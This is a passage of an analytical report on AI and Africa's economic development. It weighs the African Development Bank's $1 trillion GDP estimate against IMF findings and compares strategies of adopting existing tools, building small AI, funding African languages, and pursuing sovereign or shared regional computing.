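The baseline is also low by the Bank's current standards. If Africa kept growing by 4.5% a year without help from AI, its GDP in 2035 would be $430 billion above the $4.23 trillion baseline. Anyone who compared actual GDP with the baseline would then wrongly credit AI with more than two-fifths of the promised gain.

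Ethiopia and Rwanda have both grown by more than 6% a year for a decade, so such growth is possible in individual countries. But AI would have to supply the extra 2.2 points, partly by raising productivity. According to the IMF figures in Finance in Africa, total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy combines labour and capital, has added only about a quarter of a point a year to sub-Saharan growth over the past 25 years. More productive businesses also attract investment, but even if that investment supplied half of the 2.2 points, productivity would still have to add 1.1 points a year, more than four times what it has added from all causes together.

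The assumption about the world economy is also generous. World GDP is a little under $120 trillion and, at 3% growth, would reach about $155 trillion in 2035 at today's prices. Another $25 trillion would add about 16% to that. The 5% gain that Georgieva projects would be worth nearly $8 trillion, and Africa's 4% share of that gain would be roughly $310 billion.

### What independent estimates find

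Schindler and colleagues estimate the gains for sub-Saharan Africa from the bottom up, starting with the tasks people do at work. For each sector, they multiply the share of tasks that AI can affect by the share of firms or workers that use it and by the saving on each task. They then weight the sectors by output and add up the results.

A simplified economy with one sector shows why the answer is small. About 22% of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa are highly exposed to AI, compared with about 55% in Europe, because many Africans do manual work on farms or in informal services. Fewer than 10% of people in the region use AI, going by activity on Windows computers. If AI saved 10% of the cost of each affected task, an invented figure, the gain would be:

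22% × 10% × 10% = 0.22%

Under current conditions, the full calculation shows productivity rising by 0.2% over ten years. Higher productivity also encourages investment, so the IMF team divides the gain by one minus the share of national income that goes to owners of capital. With a capital share of about half, the 0.2% becomes a 0.4% rise in GDP. If countries adopt AI quickly and remove the main obstacles, productivity could rise by 2.1% and GDP by about 4%. *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI—If It Moves Now* (Inter Press Service, 2026), an article about the study by IMF authors, calls the gain under current conditions "little more than a rounding error", but gives it as 0.2% of GDP.

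The table applies these percentages to the Bank's baseline of $4.23 trillion. The dollar amounts for the IMF study are only approximate because its estimates leave out North Africa.

| Estimate | Rise in GDP after about ten years | Yearly gain in 2035 on the Bank's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, full progress on all five enablers | 24% | $1 trillion |
| Bank, status quo drift | 6% | $250 billion |
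| IMF study, high adoption | About 4% | About $170 billion |
| IMF study, current conditions | 0.4% | About $17 billion |

Even the Bank's scenario of failed pilots is more optimistic than the IMF study's scenario of rapid adoption. The Bank gives Africa a larger share of the AI gain than its share of the world economy, so AI would raise African GDP by a greater percentage than world GDP. But Schindler and colleagues cite a global model in which growth gains in advanced economies are more than double those in less-developed regions unless poorer countries become much better prepared. If Africa's percentage gain were half the world's, its share of the $25 trillion would be about 1.5%, or $375 billion.

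The IMF study's low estimate could easily be too low. The study presents it as a picture of present conditions, not a forecast, and leaves out any new products or discoveries that AI makes possible. The method also gives low estimates for rich countries. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who developed the version that the IMF team follows, found that AI would raise American productivity by only 0.66% over ten years. The study's measures of which jobs AI can affect come from research published between 2021 and 2023, and AI systems have become far more capable since then.

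More capable AI would increase the number of affected tasks and the saving on each. But to reach the Bank's 24%, Africa would need six times the gain in the IMF study's high-adoption scenario, and better models alone won't bring electricity or internet access to people who lack them. The $1 trillion is therefore more useful as a statement of ambition than as a forecast for a finance ministry's budget.

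### Why the plan could pay off anyway

The case for wide use of AI holds even without the $1 trillion estimate. On the IMF study's figures, the gap between current conditions and high adoption is about 3.6% of GDP, or $150 billion a year by 2035. A programme that closed a tenth of that gap would add $15 billion a year.

The IMF team's formula also supports the Bank's argument that the enablers must advance together. The formula multiplies three quantities, so doubling only the share of people who use AI doubles the gain, while doubling all three makes it eight times as large. A country that trains engineers, organises its data and funds new companies at the same time could achieve much more than the combined results of doing each separately.

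Both institutions also want many of the same reforms, including better skills, regulation and access to finance. They differ most on electricity. Schindler and colleagues put it first because around half of the region's people have no reliable power. The Bank lends for power plants but does not include electricity among its five enablers, and supplying it would add to the cost of any AI programme.

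### The AI 10 Billion Initiative

The Bank's main means of carrying out the plan is the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which it launched with UNDP and private partners at a forum in Nairobi on 9 and 10 February 2026. The partners seek to raise up to $10 billion and create up to 40 million jobs by 2035, according to the launch announcement in eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative*. The initiative is to buy shares in companies with early, unproven projects and to provide loans. The Bank planned a ten-month tour to find governments and investors willing to join.

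The launch began the process of designing the fund. *Nairobi AI Forum 2026* (2026), a report by the Embassy of Italy in Nairobi, which co-hosted the event, calls the launch a "co-design launch" and gives the target as 45 million jobs.

UNDP officials visited the Bank's headquarters in Abidjan from 5 to 7 October to move the initiative "from launch to delivery", according to UNDP (2026). In each country, the partners now plan to study where AI could raise productivity, then get public and private projects ready for funding, and finally bring governments and investors together to pay for them. They plan to start with five countries and expand to twenty by the end of 2027.

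By October the target had fallen to 25 million jobs, although the money sought was still $1 billion a year for ten years. That works out at $400 a job, up from $250 at the launch. Either amount might buy a smartphone and a short course, but not the equipment, premises and power that most new jobs require. The target makes sense only if the $10 billion attracts much more money from elsewhere, or if the partners count jobs that the initiative did only a little to create.

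The budget of $1 billion a year is also small beside the aim in other ways. The Bank's roadmap calls for private companies in one group of countries to invest at least 1% of GDP a year in AI. Across the continent, 1% of GDP would be more than $30 billion a year. Schindler and colleagues cite a projection that the five largest American technology companies will spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, or about $1 billion every half day. But $1 billion a year is realistic for a bank that provided $11 billion in financing in 2025, and preparing projects well costs much less than building them.

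None of the $10 billion has a named source so far. UNDP describes "orchestrating" $1 billion a year and says the capital already exists among governments, development lenders and private investors. The Bank's French account, allAfrica's *La Banque africaine de développement et le PNUD accélèrent l'initiative* (2026), invites funders to join but gives no committed amount. Some of the eventual total may be money that governments, lenders and investors would have spent on digital projects anyway, so only the rest would be a gain from the initiative. Whitehead (2026), in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*, reports that Akinwumi Adesina, the Bank's former president, has proposed a separate $10 billion fund for AI.

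### Progress against the 2026 milestones

The Bank attached great importance to the first year of its roadmap, which gives the African Union, governments, lenders, companies and universities a list of tasks to complete by December 2026. "Africa's challenge is no longer what to do — it is doing it on time," said Ousmane Fall, the Bank's director of industrial and trade development, in *Africa’s Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2025), the press release for the report.

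The largest is to secure the first $4 billion for an Africa AI Growth and Innovation Fund. To make the fund safer for private investors, guarantors would cover losses up to 20% of that amount, or $800 million, and the other investors would bear any further losses. The October announcements about the AI 10 Billion Initiative mention neither this fund nor the two regional computing centres whose construction was due to start by the end of the year.

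There has been some progress on access to computing. The roadmap asks companies and the African Union to offer vouchers for about 50 million GPU hours, though the Bank calls this a stretch target. A GPU hour is one hour's use of a graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most AI models. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) reports that UNDP's AI Hub and the Italian computing centre Cineca announced 1.5 million GPU hours for 130 African innovators at the forum. That is 3% of the target and gives each recipient, on average, the use of one chip for about 16 months. It is enough to adapt an existing model to a local language, but far too little to train a leading model from scratch.

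The roadmap calls for the first 5,000 certified machine-learning engineers by the end of 2026. In September the Bank, UNDP's AI Hub, Google and the training company Apolitical launched free online courses for African public officials. The courses cover the basics of AI, leadership and how to buy AI systems. The Bank's announcement, carried in allAfrica's *UNGA81* (2026), calls them "the first step in putting into practice" the report's recommendations. The courses may help officials write better rules and contracts, but they don't train engineers.

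The Bank also signed a three-year letter of intent on AI with South Korea's National Information Society Agency that month (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB Signs Three-Year AI Letter of Intent With Korea's NIA*). Such letters usually set out plans without obliging either side to spend money.

These steps are modest for a year in which the Bank had hoped to raise $4 billion and begin building computing centres. Large gains by 2035 are still possible, since the roadmap's ignition phase runs until the end of 2027. But the slow start makes the Bank's lower scenarios more likely, because pilots and training courses are easy to launch without the money needed to spread AI to millions of farms and shops.

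## The case for using existing AI tools first

The World Bank, like the African Development Bank, wants Africans to use AI widely, but it would start with tools that companies elsewhere have already built. On this view, Africa's small share of the AI investment boom matters less than how slowly its farms, firms and public offices adopt the technology.

A rough calculation supports this. The IMF study's estimates imply that high adoption would add about $150 billion a year more to African GDP by 2035 than current conditions would. The hypothetical data centre described earlier cost $1 billion and added $200 million a year to the host country's GDP. Matching $150 billion a year would take 750 of them, at a cost of $750 billion, roughly what the largest American AI companies plan to spend on infrastructure worldwide in 2026. The comparison leaves out the cost of the power lines, networks and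 training that high adoption would require, though these would also help people who never use AI.

### Adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published on 4 August 2026, presents this view most fully. It assesses what AI means for the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. Its advisory panel included a Google executive and ministers from Nigeria and Morocco, and companies that sell AI tools stand to gain if governments follow its advice.

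The argument starts from poor countries' shortage of doctors, farm advisers and skilled officials, who can take generations to train. AI can fill part of the gap, for instance by helping a nurse interpret a medical scan. A country can benefit from the technology without having invented it. The World Bank says that the countries that gained most from steam power, electricity and computers had built the necessary foundations and developed applications quickly, but were not always the inventors.

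It recommends three steps, each of which needs more money and skill than the one before.

| Step | What a country does | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Uses finished tools made elsewhere | A shopkeeper asks a chatbot for marketing advice | Electricity, phone or internet access, basic schooling |
| Adapt | Changes existing tools to suit local conditions | A developer adds local soil and crop data to a sowing app | Also some compute, local-language data and AI skills |
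| Advance | Builds leading models and the infrastructure behind them | A company trains a large language model from scratch | Also advanced chips, large data centres and top researchers |

Adopting AI tools without adapting them often disappoints because models reflect their training data. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Another tool, which screens people with diabetes for eye disease, rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images. The World Bank therefore expects adaptation to bring the largest benefits. Developers can connect a model to local documents, train it further on local data or build it into a popular messaging app.

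The World Bank report considers developing advanced AI unrealistic for most countries in the near future. Five American companies are on course for capital spending of 1.8 times South Africa's GDP in 2026. A government that bought advanced chips before it had reliable power and enough engineers would own expensive machines that sat idle and soon went out of date. The report's press release, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), says that taking the steps in order avoids "costly and inefficient attempts" to copy advanced AI too early.

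### Small AI

Small AI is the World Bank's name for low-cost AI tools that work on basic phones and with weak power or internet. Some use a model small enough to run on the user's own device. A model's size depends on how many parameters it has, which are the numbers that store what it has learned. If developers compress each parameter to half a byte, 2 billion parameters take up 1 gigabyte, which fits on many smartphones. A model with 500 billion parameters would take up 250 gigabytes and need data-centre hardware. The small model has less general knowledge, but it can outperform a large one on a narrow task. Nuru, an app that diagnoses diseased leaves, can run on a phone with no connection.

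Other tools keep a large model in a data centre and let people reach it by text message or voice call. This suits low-income countries, where many more people own a basic phone than a smartphone. Rori, a mathematics tutoring tool in Ghana, provides lessons by text message for as little as $5 a student. Even at that price, reaching 100 million African pupils would cost $500 million, half of the AI 10 Billion Initiative's annual fundraising target.

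A text-message service works on simple phones, but it stops as soon as the company that runs the model cuts it off. An offline app keeps working even if its maker goes bankrupt or leaves the country.

### The October update on Africa

In October the World Bank applied this argument to Africa in *Building AI-Readiness*, the latest edition of its Africa Economic Update. According to Whitehead (2026), in *World Bank Tells Sub-Saharan Africa to Build Small AI, Not Frontier Systems*, the Bank advises concentrating on affordable, locally adapted applications that run on slow networks.

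The update measures how far the region is from being able to use AI well. According to *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, a World Bank blog post about the findings, sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's population but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, or about one-thirtieth of the world average per person. The 18% seems to describe the whole continent, since sub-Saharan Africa has about 16% of the world's people, but using the lower figure barely changes the gap. Only 5% of the region's data centres are ready for AI. If those are about as large as the others, they hold roughly 0.03% of world capacity. Some 900 million people are offline.

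Countries that are better prepared for AI don't always use it more. In early 2026, the share of the workforce using generative AI ranged from 7.2% in Rwanda to 23.1% in South Africa, according to Camara's *IA en Afrique* (2026). Yet the World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* identifies 24 countries that score better than expected on the 2023 edition of the IMF's AI readiness index, and Rwanda is the only low-income one. Rwanda has an office for responsible AI and strong privacy laws, and is the only one of the world's 25 low-income countries with a published national AI strategy. These measures help a government manage AI, but people also need a device and a connection to use it, and South Africans, who are far richer, can more easily afford both.

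The World Bank's *Regional Economic Updates* (2026) lists what governments should build: reliable electricity, connectivity, skills, data, computing infrastructure and strong institutions. It doesn't rank them, but the World Development Report suggests a rough order for spending. Electricity, internet access and schooling come first because every user needs them. Compute and shared data matter mainly to developers who adapt tools, and the World Bank says the more basic foundations "arguably matter even more". The October update calls for neighbouring countries to share the high fixed costs of digital infrastructure.

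Many places are still far from having the basics. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access, and 89% of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text. A tutor that works by text message is little use to a child who can't read, so some tools will have to use speech. The World Bank is helping to fund electricity through Mission 300, a programme to connect 300 million people by 2030. Debt payments limit how much governments can add, according to the World Bank's *Africa* page.

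### Doumba's case for a slower start

Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's minister for the digital economy, also wants countries to proceed in order, but he worries more about moving too fast. His essay *Why Africa should sequence, not rush into AI* and one by Dabalen, Kassa and colleagues both appear in *Leveraging Technology, Trade, and Integration*, a chapter of a report from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

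Doumba starts from the premise that much of Africa still keeps its records on paper. At a community hospital in Gabon, staff keep the patient register by hand, and nurses sometimes misplace entire patient histories. Only 38% of Africans use the internet, compared with 68% of people worldwide. AI can't analyse records that exist only in a ledger. This is also a serious problem for the World Bank's advice that governments use AI mainly for back-office forecasting and sorting, which require good records. Kenya's courts, for example, use AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators, which would be impossible without digital case files. The lack of digital records is a weaker objection to small AI, since neither a leaf-diagnosis app nor a mathematics tutor needs a hospital's records.

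Doumba argues that a technology brings benefits only where the skills, suppliers and institutions to use it already exist. His example is Ghana, where ambitious factories built by the state in the 1950s and 1960s faltered because they depended on imported inputs and had few links to local businesses. He fears that AI will bring "premature automation" in the same way. But a clinic can cancel a software subscription more easily than a state can undo a large investment in a factory. Ghana's experience is therefore a better warning against building data centres too early than against trying existing tools.

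His third premise is that AI could displace call-centre workers in Kenya and Rwanda or back-office staff in Nigeria before other work exists. Nearly 12 million Africans enter the job market each year, but the continent creates only about 3 million formal jobs. The World Bank shares the worry about call centres but is more hopeful overall. It estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in developing countries and make another 16.2% notably more productive, while in rich countries it could automate 14.2%. Delaying adoption also wouldn't protect jobs that foreign companies choose to automate. If a British company replaces its Nairobi call centre with software, Kenya loses the jobs whether or not Kenyan businesses use AI.

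Doumba warns of a "digital dependency cycle" in which Africa would export raw data and import finished algorithms, much as it has long exported raw minerals, and most of the value would go elsewhere.

He concludes from these premises that coming late is an advantage if governments use the time well. He says they should digitise records and make their systems exchange data, build digital payments, identity systems and local data centres, and test AI in small controlled trials before it spreads. He points to Brazil, a latecomer whose instant-payment network, Pix, now serves more than 160 million people.

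Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, draws nearly the opposite lesson from history. Britain was about four times richer per person than India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times richer by the end of the twentieth century. He wants developing countries to hurry so that they don't fall behind again, but he accepts that speed won't help a country without foundations. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) quotes his warning that AI "could widen rather than narrow the gap between rich and poor countries".

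The two men disagree less than their language suggests, because the right pace depends on the tool. A farming app that needs no government records can spread now, and farmers can stop using it if it gives poor advice. Software that decides who receives welfare payments should not be used until the records are reliable and people can appeal its decisions.

### Rent and withdrawal of access

Doumba's warning about dependency is also the main objection to relying on tools made elsewhere. Users keep paying foreign suppliers, who can raise their prices once customers depend on them. Suppose a Kenyan bank pays an American AI company $1 million a year and saves $4 million in other costs, for a net gain of $3 million. If the bank had no alternative, the supplier could charge $3.5 million and the bank would still pay, but only $500,000 of the gain would stay in Kenya.

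The World Bank replies that customers have alternatives. The cost of using advanced language models has fallen considerably, and developers can download and modify many others, including Llama from the United States, Qwen from China and Mistral from France. As long as customers can switch easily, no supplier can take most of the gain. This argument is convincing for now, but it depends on companies continuing to release their models. The World Bank itself finds that the open share of notable new models has fallen steadily since 2020, and calls this a closing window.

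Competition between suppliers offers less protection if a foreign government orders its companies to withdraw. Of the 17 leading listed AI companies that the World Bank identifies, 13 have their headquarters in the United States or China. Gill acknowledges that poorer countries could be forced to choose between rival systems. An African ministry that used two American suppliers would be protected if one raised its prices, but not if the United States imposed an export ban.

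To reduce this risk, the World Bank advises governments to buy interoperable models and cloud services from several countries, so that they can replace one without rebuilding the rest. It sees no need to build every layer at home in pursuit of "AI sovereignty". Its examples are Brazil's Pix and India's UPI, payment networks that each let many banks and apps compete on one shared system. However, Brazilian and Indian institutions run those systems, so both examples show the value of competition on a shared system that the country controls, which is closer to Doumba's position than to relying on imports.

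Downloaded models give better protection, because their makers can't recall the copies. Small models run on laptops and phones, but large ones need a data centre, so a country that rents all its computing abroad could lose access to a large model it has already downloaded. This is a good argument for some local compute, though a modest amount would keep essential services running.

### Where skills form

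Another objection is that people learn most where they build the technology. In the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the World Bank, skilled workers attract companies and investors, whose money funds more research and start-ups, which attract more skilled workers. Latecomers find it increasingly hard to catch up. A country that only buys finished tools may never develop the skills to build its own.

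The World Bank answers that adaptation also teaches skills. A developer who adapts a model to Hausa or Amharic has to collect data, train the model and test the results, all of which are useful skills for more advanced work. There is some evidence that this is already happening. AI-related activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is only slightly lower in middle-income countries than in high-income ones. But most of Africa's poorest people live in countries with far fewer programmers, and *Building AI-Readiness* finds that innovation is concentrated in a few places such as Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, according to Camara. The objection is therefore strong against adoption alone but weaker against adaptation if African developers do the adapting.

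### What would have to be true

This view is right only if existing tools, once adapted where necessary, raise output by more than they cost. The World Bank reports promising trials but says definitive evidence of faster growth or better services at scale is hard to find. The gains must also reach workers outside offices. Camara reports the World Bank's warning that, without corrective policies, the gains could go almost entirely to highly skilled workers and formal firms, while most Africans work informally.

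Suppliers must also keep competing, or enough good open models must remain available. If neither happens, foreign companies could take most of the gain even if Africa uses AI widely.

Governments must also find money for electricity and internet access. Slow adoption is partly due to too little investment, even if power lines and phone masts matter more than AI chips. The AI boom can add to the cost of adoption by making transformers and phones more expensive.

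Finally, the case depends on foreign data centres serving African users nearly as well as local ones would. Researchers could test this by comparing countries with similar incomes, electricity supply and internet access. If those with more local compute took up AI much faster, Africa's small share of the investment boom would matter more than the World Bank believes.

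## The case for African-owned computing, models and funds

Some African leaders think that importing AI, even cheaply, would repeat the continent's experience with raw materials. They want Africans to own part of the industry, so that profits, skills and control stay in Africa. The most prominent of them is Akinwumi Adesina, who led the African Development Bank from 2015 to 2025. Benedict Oramah, the former head of the African Export-Import Bank, similarly thinks that Africa must build its own models, "not just supply the data", as the headline of ThisDay's *Benedict Oramah* (2026) puts it.

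### Adesina's fund

In October 2026, Adesina warned that Africa must not become merely a consumer of technologies from elsewhere, according to allAfrica. He urged African innovators to design AI for local languages, businesses, farms and schools, which is close to what the World Bank means by adaptation. In Johannesburg the same month, he went much further, saying of AI that "we must prepare people to build it," as Babatunde reports in *Adesina* (2026). He called for investment in semiconductors, robotics and cybersecurity as well as AI, and for universities, laboratories and computing infrastructure that would let Africans create their own intellectual property.

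At a conference in Abuja, Adesina proposed a $10 billion fund for African AI, which would anchor a wider effort to raise $50 billion over ten years (Odoh, 2026, *Former AfDB President Adesina Proposes $10bn To Fund Africa’s AI Technology*). allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) dates the conference to 3 November. Whitehead calls the fund the Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund. It is unrelated to the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which the Bank runs with UNDP.

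An anchor investor commits money early so that others feel safe investing too. If the $10 billion counts towards the $50 billion, each dollar in the fund would have to attract four more. Adesina now chairs the Global Africa Investment Summit, so he can bring investors together, but he no longer has a development bank's money to lend.

African institutional investors could in principle provide the $50 billion, which is 1.25% of the roughly $4 trillion they hold by Bradlow's count. But pension funds have to pay pensions, and early AI projects are a poor match for that duty. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), a University of Oxford paper, finds that a country's first data centres and research programmes offer investors little commercial reward. It recommends government loans and grants at first, and more private money once projects have clear milestones and perhaps some revenue. Governments and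 development banks would therefore probably have to provide much of the first $10 billion, though many African governments already struggle with debt.

Adesina's Johannesburg speech is the best guide to what the money might buy. $10 billion would cover laboratories, university posts and a few computing centres. An advanced chip factory can cost $20 billion or more, so any money for semiconductors would have to go to cheaper work such as chip design or packaging.

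### The African Union's strategy and the Kigali fund

The African Union adopted its Continental AI Strategy in 2024. The strategy calls for an African Charter on Trustworthy AI and sets common goals, but national governments have to carry most of them out. By April 2026 about 17 of the 54 African countries had adopted national AI strategies, according to the list in *AI governance in Africa* by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD also drew on a workshop in Nairobi, where officials from 12 African governments said they had trouble turning strategies into working programmes because money is short and responsibility for AI is spread over several ministries.

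The largest proposed fund comes from a summit in Kigali in April 2025. The summit's Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which had 54 signatories including the African Union, announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund (TechArena, 2025). The money is to come from public, private and philanthropic sources, according to Khoza's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund* (2025). The fund would equal about 2% of Africa's yearly GDP, but a declaration doesn't oblige its signatories to pay.

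The summit also endorsed, in principle, an Africa AI Council of public and private members to speed up the work. News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* warns that coordinating 54 legal systems will be hard for the council from the start. It recommends that the fund publish its investments and submit to outside audits, so that politicians can't steer the money to their allies.

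| Plan | Size | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund (Kigali, April 2025) | $60 billion | A declared target and the types of funder |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative (African Development Bank and UNDP, February 2026) | Up to $10 billion | A delivery plan that starts with five countries |
| Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund (Adesina, November 2026) | $10 billion, to anchor $50 billion | A proposal |
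| Africa Finance Corporation commitment (May 2026) | $100 million | A commitment to technology funds |

The smallest of the four plans is the most concrete. Dludla (2026) reports that the Africa Finance Corporation, a development lender based in Lagos, will invest $100 million through funds that back African technology companies, with an emphasis on African-owned fund managers. The other three plans have targets that add up to about $120 billion, but that total is misleading because their promoters would approach many of the same lenders and donors.

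### UNECA's argument about incomplete data chains

The fullest economic argument for building more of the industry in Africa is in the *Economic Report on Africa 2026*, which the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA) released on 2 April 2026. The report describes a chain in which data are generated, stored, processed, analysed and finally put to economic use, gaining value at each stage. UNECA argues that African chains are incomplete because the continent has few data centres, high processing costs and scattered datasets that don't work together. Most African data are stored in foreign data centres.

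Suppose a phone company in Ghana records how often customers top up their accounts. A foreign firm turns the records into credit scores and sells them to Ghanaian banks for $10 million a year. The banks make better loans, but most of the $10 million counts towards another country's GDP. If a firm in Accra did the same work, Ghana would keep the wages and profits.

The comparison with minerals is limited because a mine can sell a tonne of copper only once, whereas the phone company still has its records after sharing them. UNECA itself says that data grow in value when people analyse and share them. A server in Accra adds very little if nobody uses the records it holds, whereas an analyst in Accra adds most of the value in Ghana even when renting a server in Frankfurt. Analysis is therefore the most valuable stage to bring home, and it depends more on people than on buildings.

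UNECA's figures on research and education are discouraging. Africa accounts for about 1.3% of world spending on research and development, less than half its share of world GDP. Its enrolment in higher education is 9%, compared with 42% worldwide. UNECA also finds that innovation in African services comes mainly from spreading and adapting technology and from new business models, rather than from formal research. This finding supports the World Bank's case at least as much as Adesina's.

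To lower costs, UNECA recommends building data centres and power plants together. The data centre's operator promises to buy electricity for years, which makes it easier to borrow money for the plant. UNECA also wants countries to use the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), an agreement to remove trade barriers across the continent, to reach a larger market. If a health-advice service costs $5 million to develop, a company with 1 million users must recover $5 from each of them. With 20 million users in several countries, it needs only 25 cents from each.

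### Why African languages need separate investment

According to *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa* (Adegoke, 2026), African officials and technology leaders now worry that large language models leave out the languages their people speak. Africans speak about 2,000 languages, most of which have little text online for a model to learn from. A model trained on little Hausa text makes more mistakes in Hausa and may miss local meanings. Using it in Hausa can also cost more, because models tend to split words into more tokens in languages that are rare in their training data, and suppliers usually charge by the token.

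IrokoBench, a test by David Adelani and colleagues, has human-translated questions on logic, mathematics and general knowledge in 17 African languages. Models available in 2024 did much worse in these languages than in English or French. The best open model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, reached only 63% of the performance of the best closed one, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Models have improved greatly since then, so the scores probably overstate today's gaps. But they weaken the World Bank's assurance that customers can always switch to an open model, because a bank that works in Yoruba may have to wait much longer for a good substitute than one that works in English.

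Commercial developers may neglect a language even when its speakers would benefit. Take a language with 5 million speakers, and suppose that 10% of them use AI and 2% of those users pay $20 a year. The developer earns:

5,000,000 × 10% × 2% × $20 = $200,000 a year

If good support for the language costs $500,000 a year, the developer loses money. Yet if each of the 500,000 users gains $5 from better advice, the total benefit is $2.5 million. Competitors can also copy an open dataset without paying for it, which gives a company less reason to fund one. This is a good argument for public or charitable funding, though the money could go to foreign developers as well as African ones. African researchers have the advantage of knowing the dialects, and they can more easily win the trust of the people they record.

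African researchers have already achieved a lot with little money. Masakhane, a research network that began in 2018, has developed open benchmarks covering more than 100 African languages, according to the OECD. Its members also publish datasets for translation, speech recognition and hate-speech detection. In 2025 the African Next Voices project, led by researchers in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. If the grant covered the whole cost, that is about $120,000 per language. In February 2026, Google and African partners released WAXAL, a collection of speech in 21 languages. Google supported the work, but the African institutions kept ownership of the data they had collected.

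Governments have developed models too. Egypt's Karnak handles Arabic, and officials already use it to process government documents. Nigeria's Atlas covers Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English. Its developers adapted the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 rather than training a model from scratch, so Nigeria's best-known "build" project is also an example of adapting, the World Bank's second step. According to the OECD, Nigeria accepts that training a leading model would cost too much, and concentrates on good data and on specialised models for farming, health, law and public administration.

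The evidence on languages supports spending on data and researchers much more clearly than spending on data centres. Collecting speech data for another 100 languages at $120,000 each would cost $12 million, about 0.1% of Adesina's fund.

### Four meanings of ownership

Politicians often use "sovereign AI" to cover servers in Africa, African ownership, legal control of data, and the ability to build models. A country can have any one of these without the others.

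If an American company builds a data centre in Nairobi, the servers are in Africa but the profits belong to Americans. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American authorities can also demand data that the company holds abroad. A Nigerian pension fund that buys shares in a German data centre owns part of the business, but the servers are in Germany.

Kenya has shown that a country can exercise legal control with neither. In 2025 its High Court ordered Worldcoin, a foreign cryptocurrency project that had scanned Kenyans' irises, to delete the data. The order relied on Kenyan law and the project's wish to operate in Kenya. A small country has less power to enforce such an order if the company could leave without losing much. Researchers can also learn to build models on rented machines abroad, as many in Africa do.

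| Benefit | Servers on African soil | African ownership | Legal control of data | Ability to build models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local wages, taxes and electricity sales | Needed | – | – | – |
| Profits for African investors | – | Needed | – | – |
| Privacy rights that courts can enforce | Helps | Helps | Needed | – |
| Good tools for smaller languages | – | – | Helps | Needed |
| Service that continues if a foreign supplier withdraws | Needed | Needed | Helps | Needed |

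Continued service is the hardest benefit of ownership to secure. A ministry must hold a copy of the model, run it on machines that no foreign owner can switch off, and employ engineers who can maintain it. Even then, it will need replacement chips, and the OECD notes that a few suppliers and their governments' foreign policies affect who can buy GPUs. During an export ban, an African owner can keep existing machines running but can't replace them or add more, so ownership protects service for a few years.

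The claim about profits is weaker than it appears. Suppose African investors put $1 billion into a data centre and earn 12%, or $120 million a year. If they could have earned 10% from a port or a cement works, they gain only $20 million a year by choosing the data centre. If they borrowed the $1 billion from foreign lenders at 10%, $100 million a year goes abroad as interest. The highest profits in AI have gone to companies with few competitors, especially the makers of advanced chips. An African-owned data centre has to buy from those companies, at prices that include their profit margins, like any other customer.

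The term "sovereign" can hide these differences. Backers of the Aeonian Project, a data centre planned beside Uganda's Karuma hydropower plant, call its supercomputer sovereign, but iAfrica reports that the consortium includes global partners and has Nvidia's support. The project could bring electricity sales and local access to compute. Whether its profits stay in Africa depends on who holds the shares, and contracts and the law would have to protect Ugandans' data.

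### Shared regional facilities

If every country built its own centre, many of the machines would stand idle and soon go out of date. A government that spent $80 million on 2,000 GPUs and replaced them after five years would pay $16 million a year. In constant use, the GPUs would provide 17.5 million hours a year at about 90 cents an hour, before power and staff. If local users needed only a quarter of those hours, each hour used would cost $3.65, and the government could probably rent more cheaply abroad.

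Sharing a centre evens out demand, because a university in one country can use the chips while a ministry in another has no work for them. It also allows larger projects, because ten countries with 200 GPUs each can't easily combine them to train one model. The chips have to exchange data constantly over very fast connections, usually within one building.

The MIT Kuo Sharper Center, which studies entrepreneurship and prosperity, calls 2,000 GPUs a symbolic step for a continent of 1.5 billion people, enough for only a handful of meaningful projects. That is right for training large models from scratch but far too pessimistic for adapting existing ones. In February, UNDP's AI Hub and Cineca offered African innovators computing time averaging about 11,500 GPU hours each. At that rate, 2,000 GPUs could support around 1,500 projects a year. One or two well-run regional centres could therefore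 meet much of the demand from developers of language and farming tools.

Support for this approach is broad. The OECD concludes that neither building nor buying alone is viable for most countries, and recommends shared computing, common standards and rules for moving data across borders. UNDP's *Africa’s AI Moment* states that "Sovereignty is not isolation". News Ghana expects regional compute to bring better long-term returns than prestige projects. The East African Community, a bloc of eight states, has committed to a Regional AI Technologies Fund and to systems that run on regional infrastructure and work in languages such as Kiswahili.

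National data laws could make it hard for African countries to share data centres. If Kenya, Tanzania and Rwanda each required hospitals to keep records in the country, none of them could use a centre in Uganda for medical AI. The MIT Kuo Sharper Center suggests using the AfCFTA's Digital Trade Protocol to pool data centres and compute, but governments would first have to accept that their data is safe enough in another country. Estonia accepted this in 2017, when it agreed to keep backup copies of government records in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. Estonia controls the data, and Luxembourg's authorities can't enter the site without permission. The African Development Bank has borrowed the term for the four regional centres in its roadmap.

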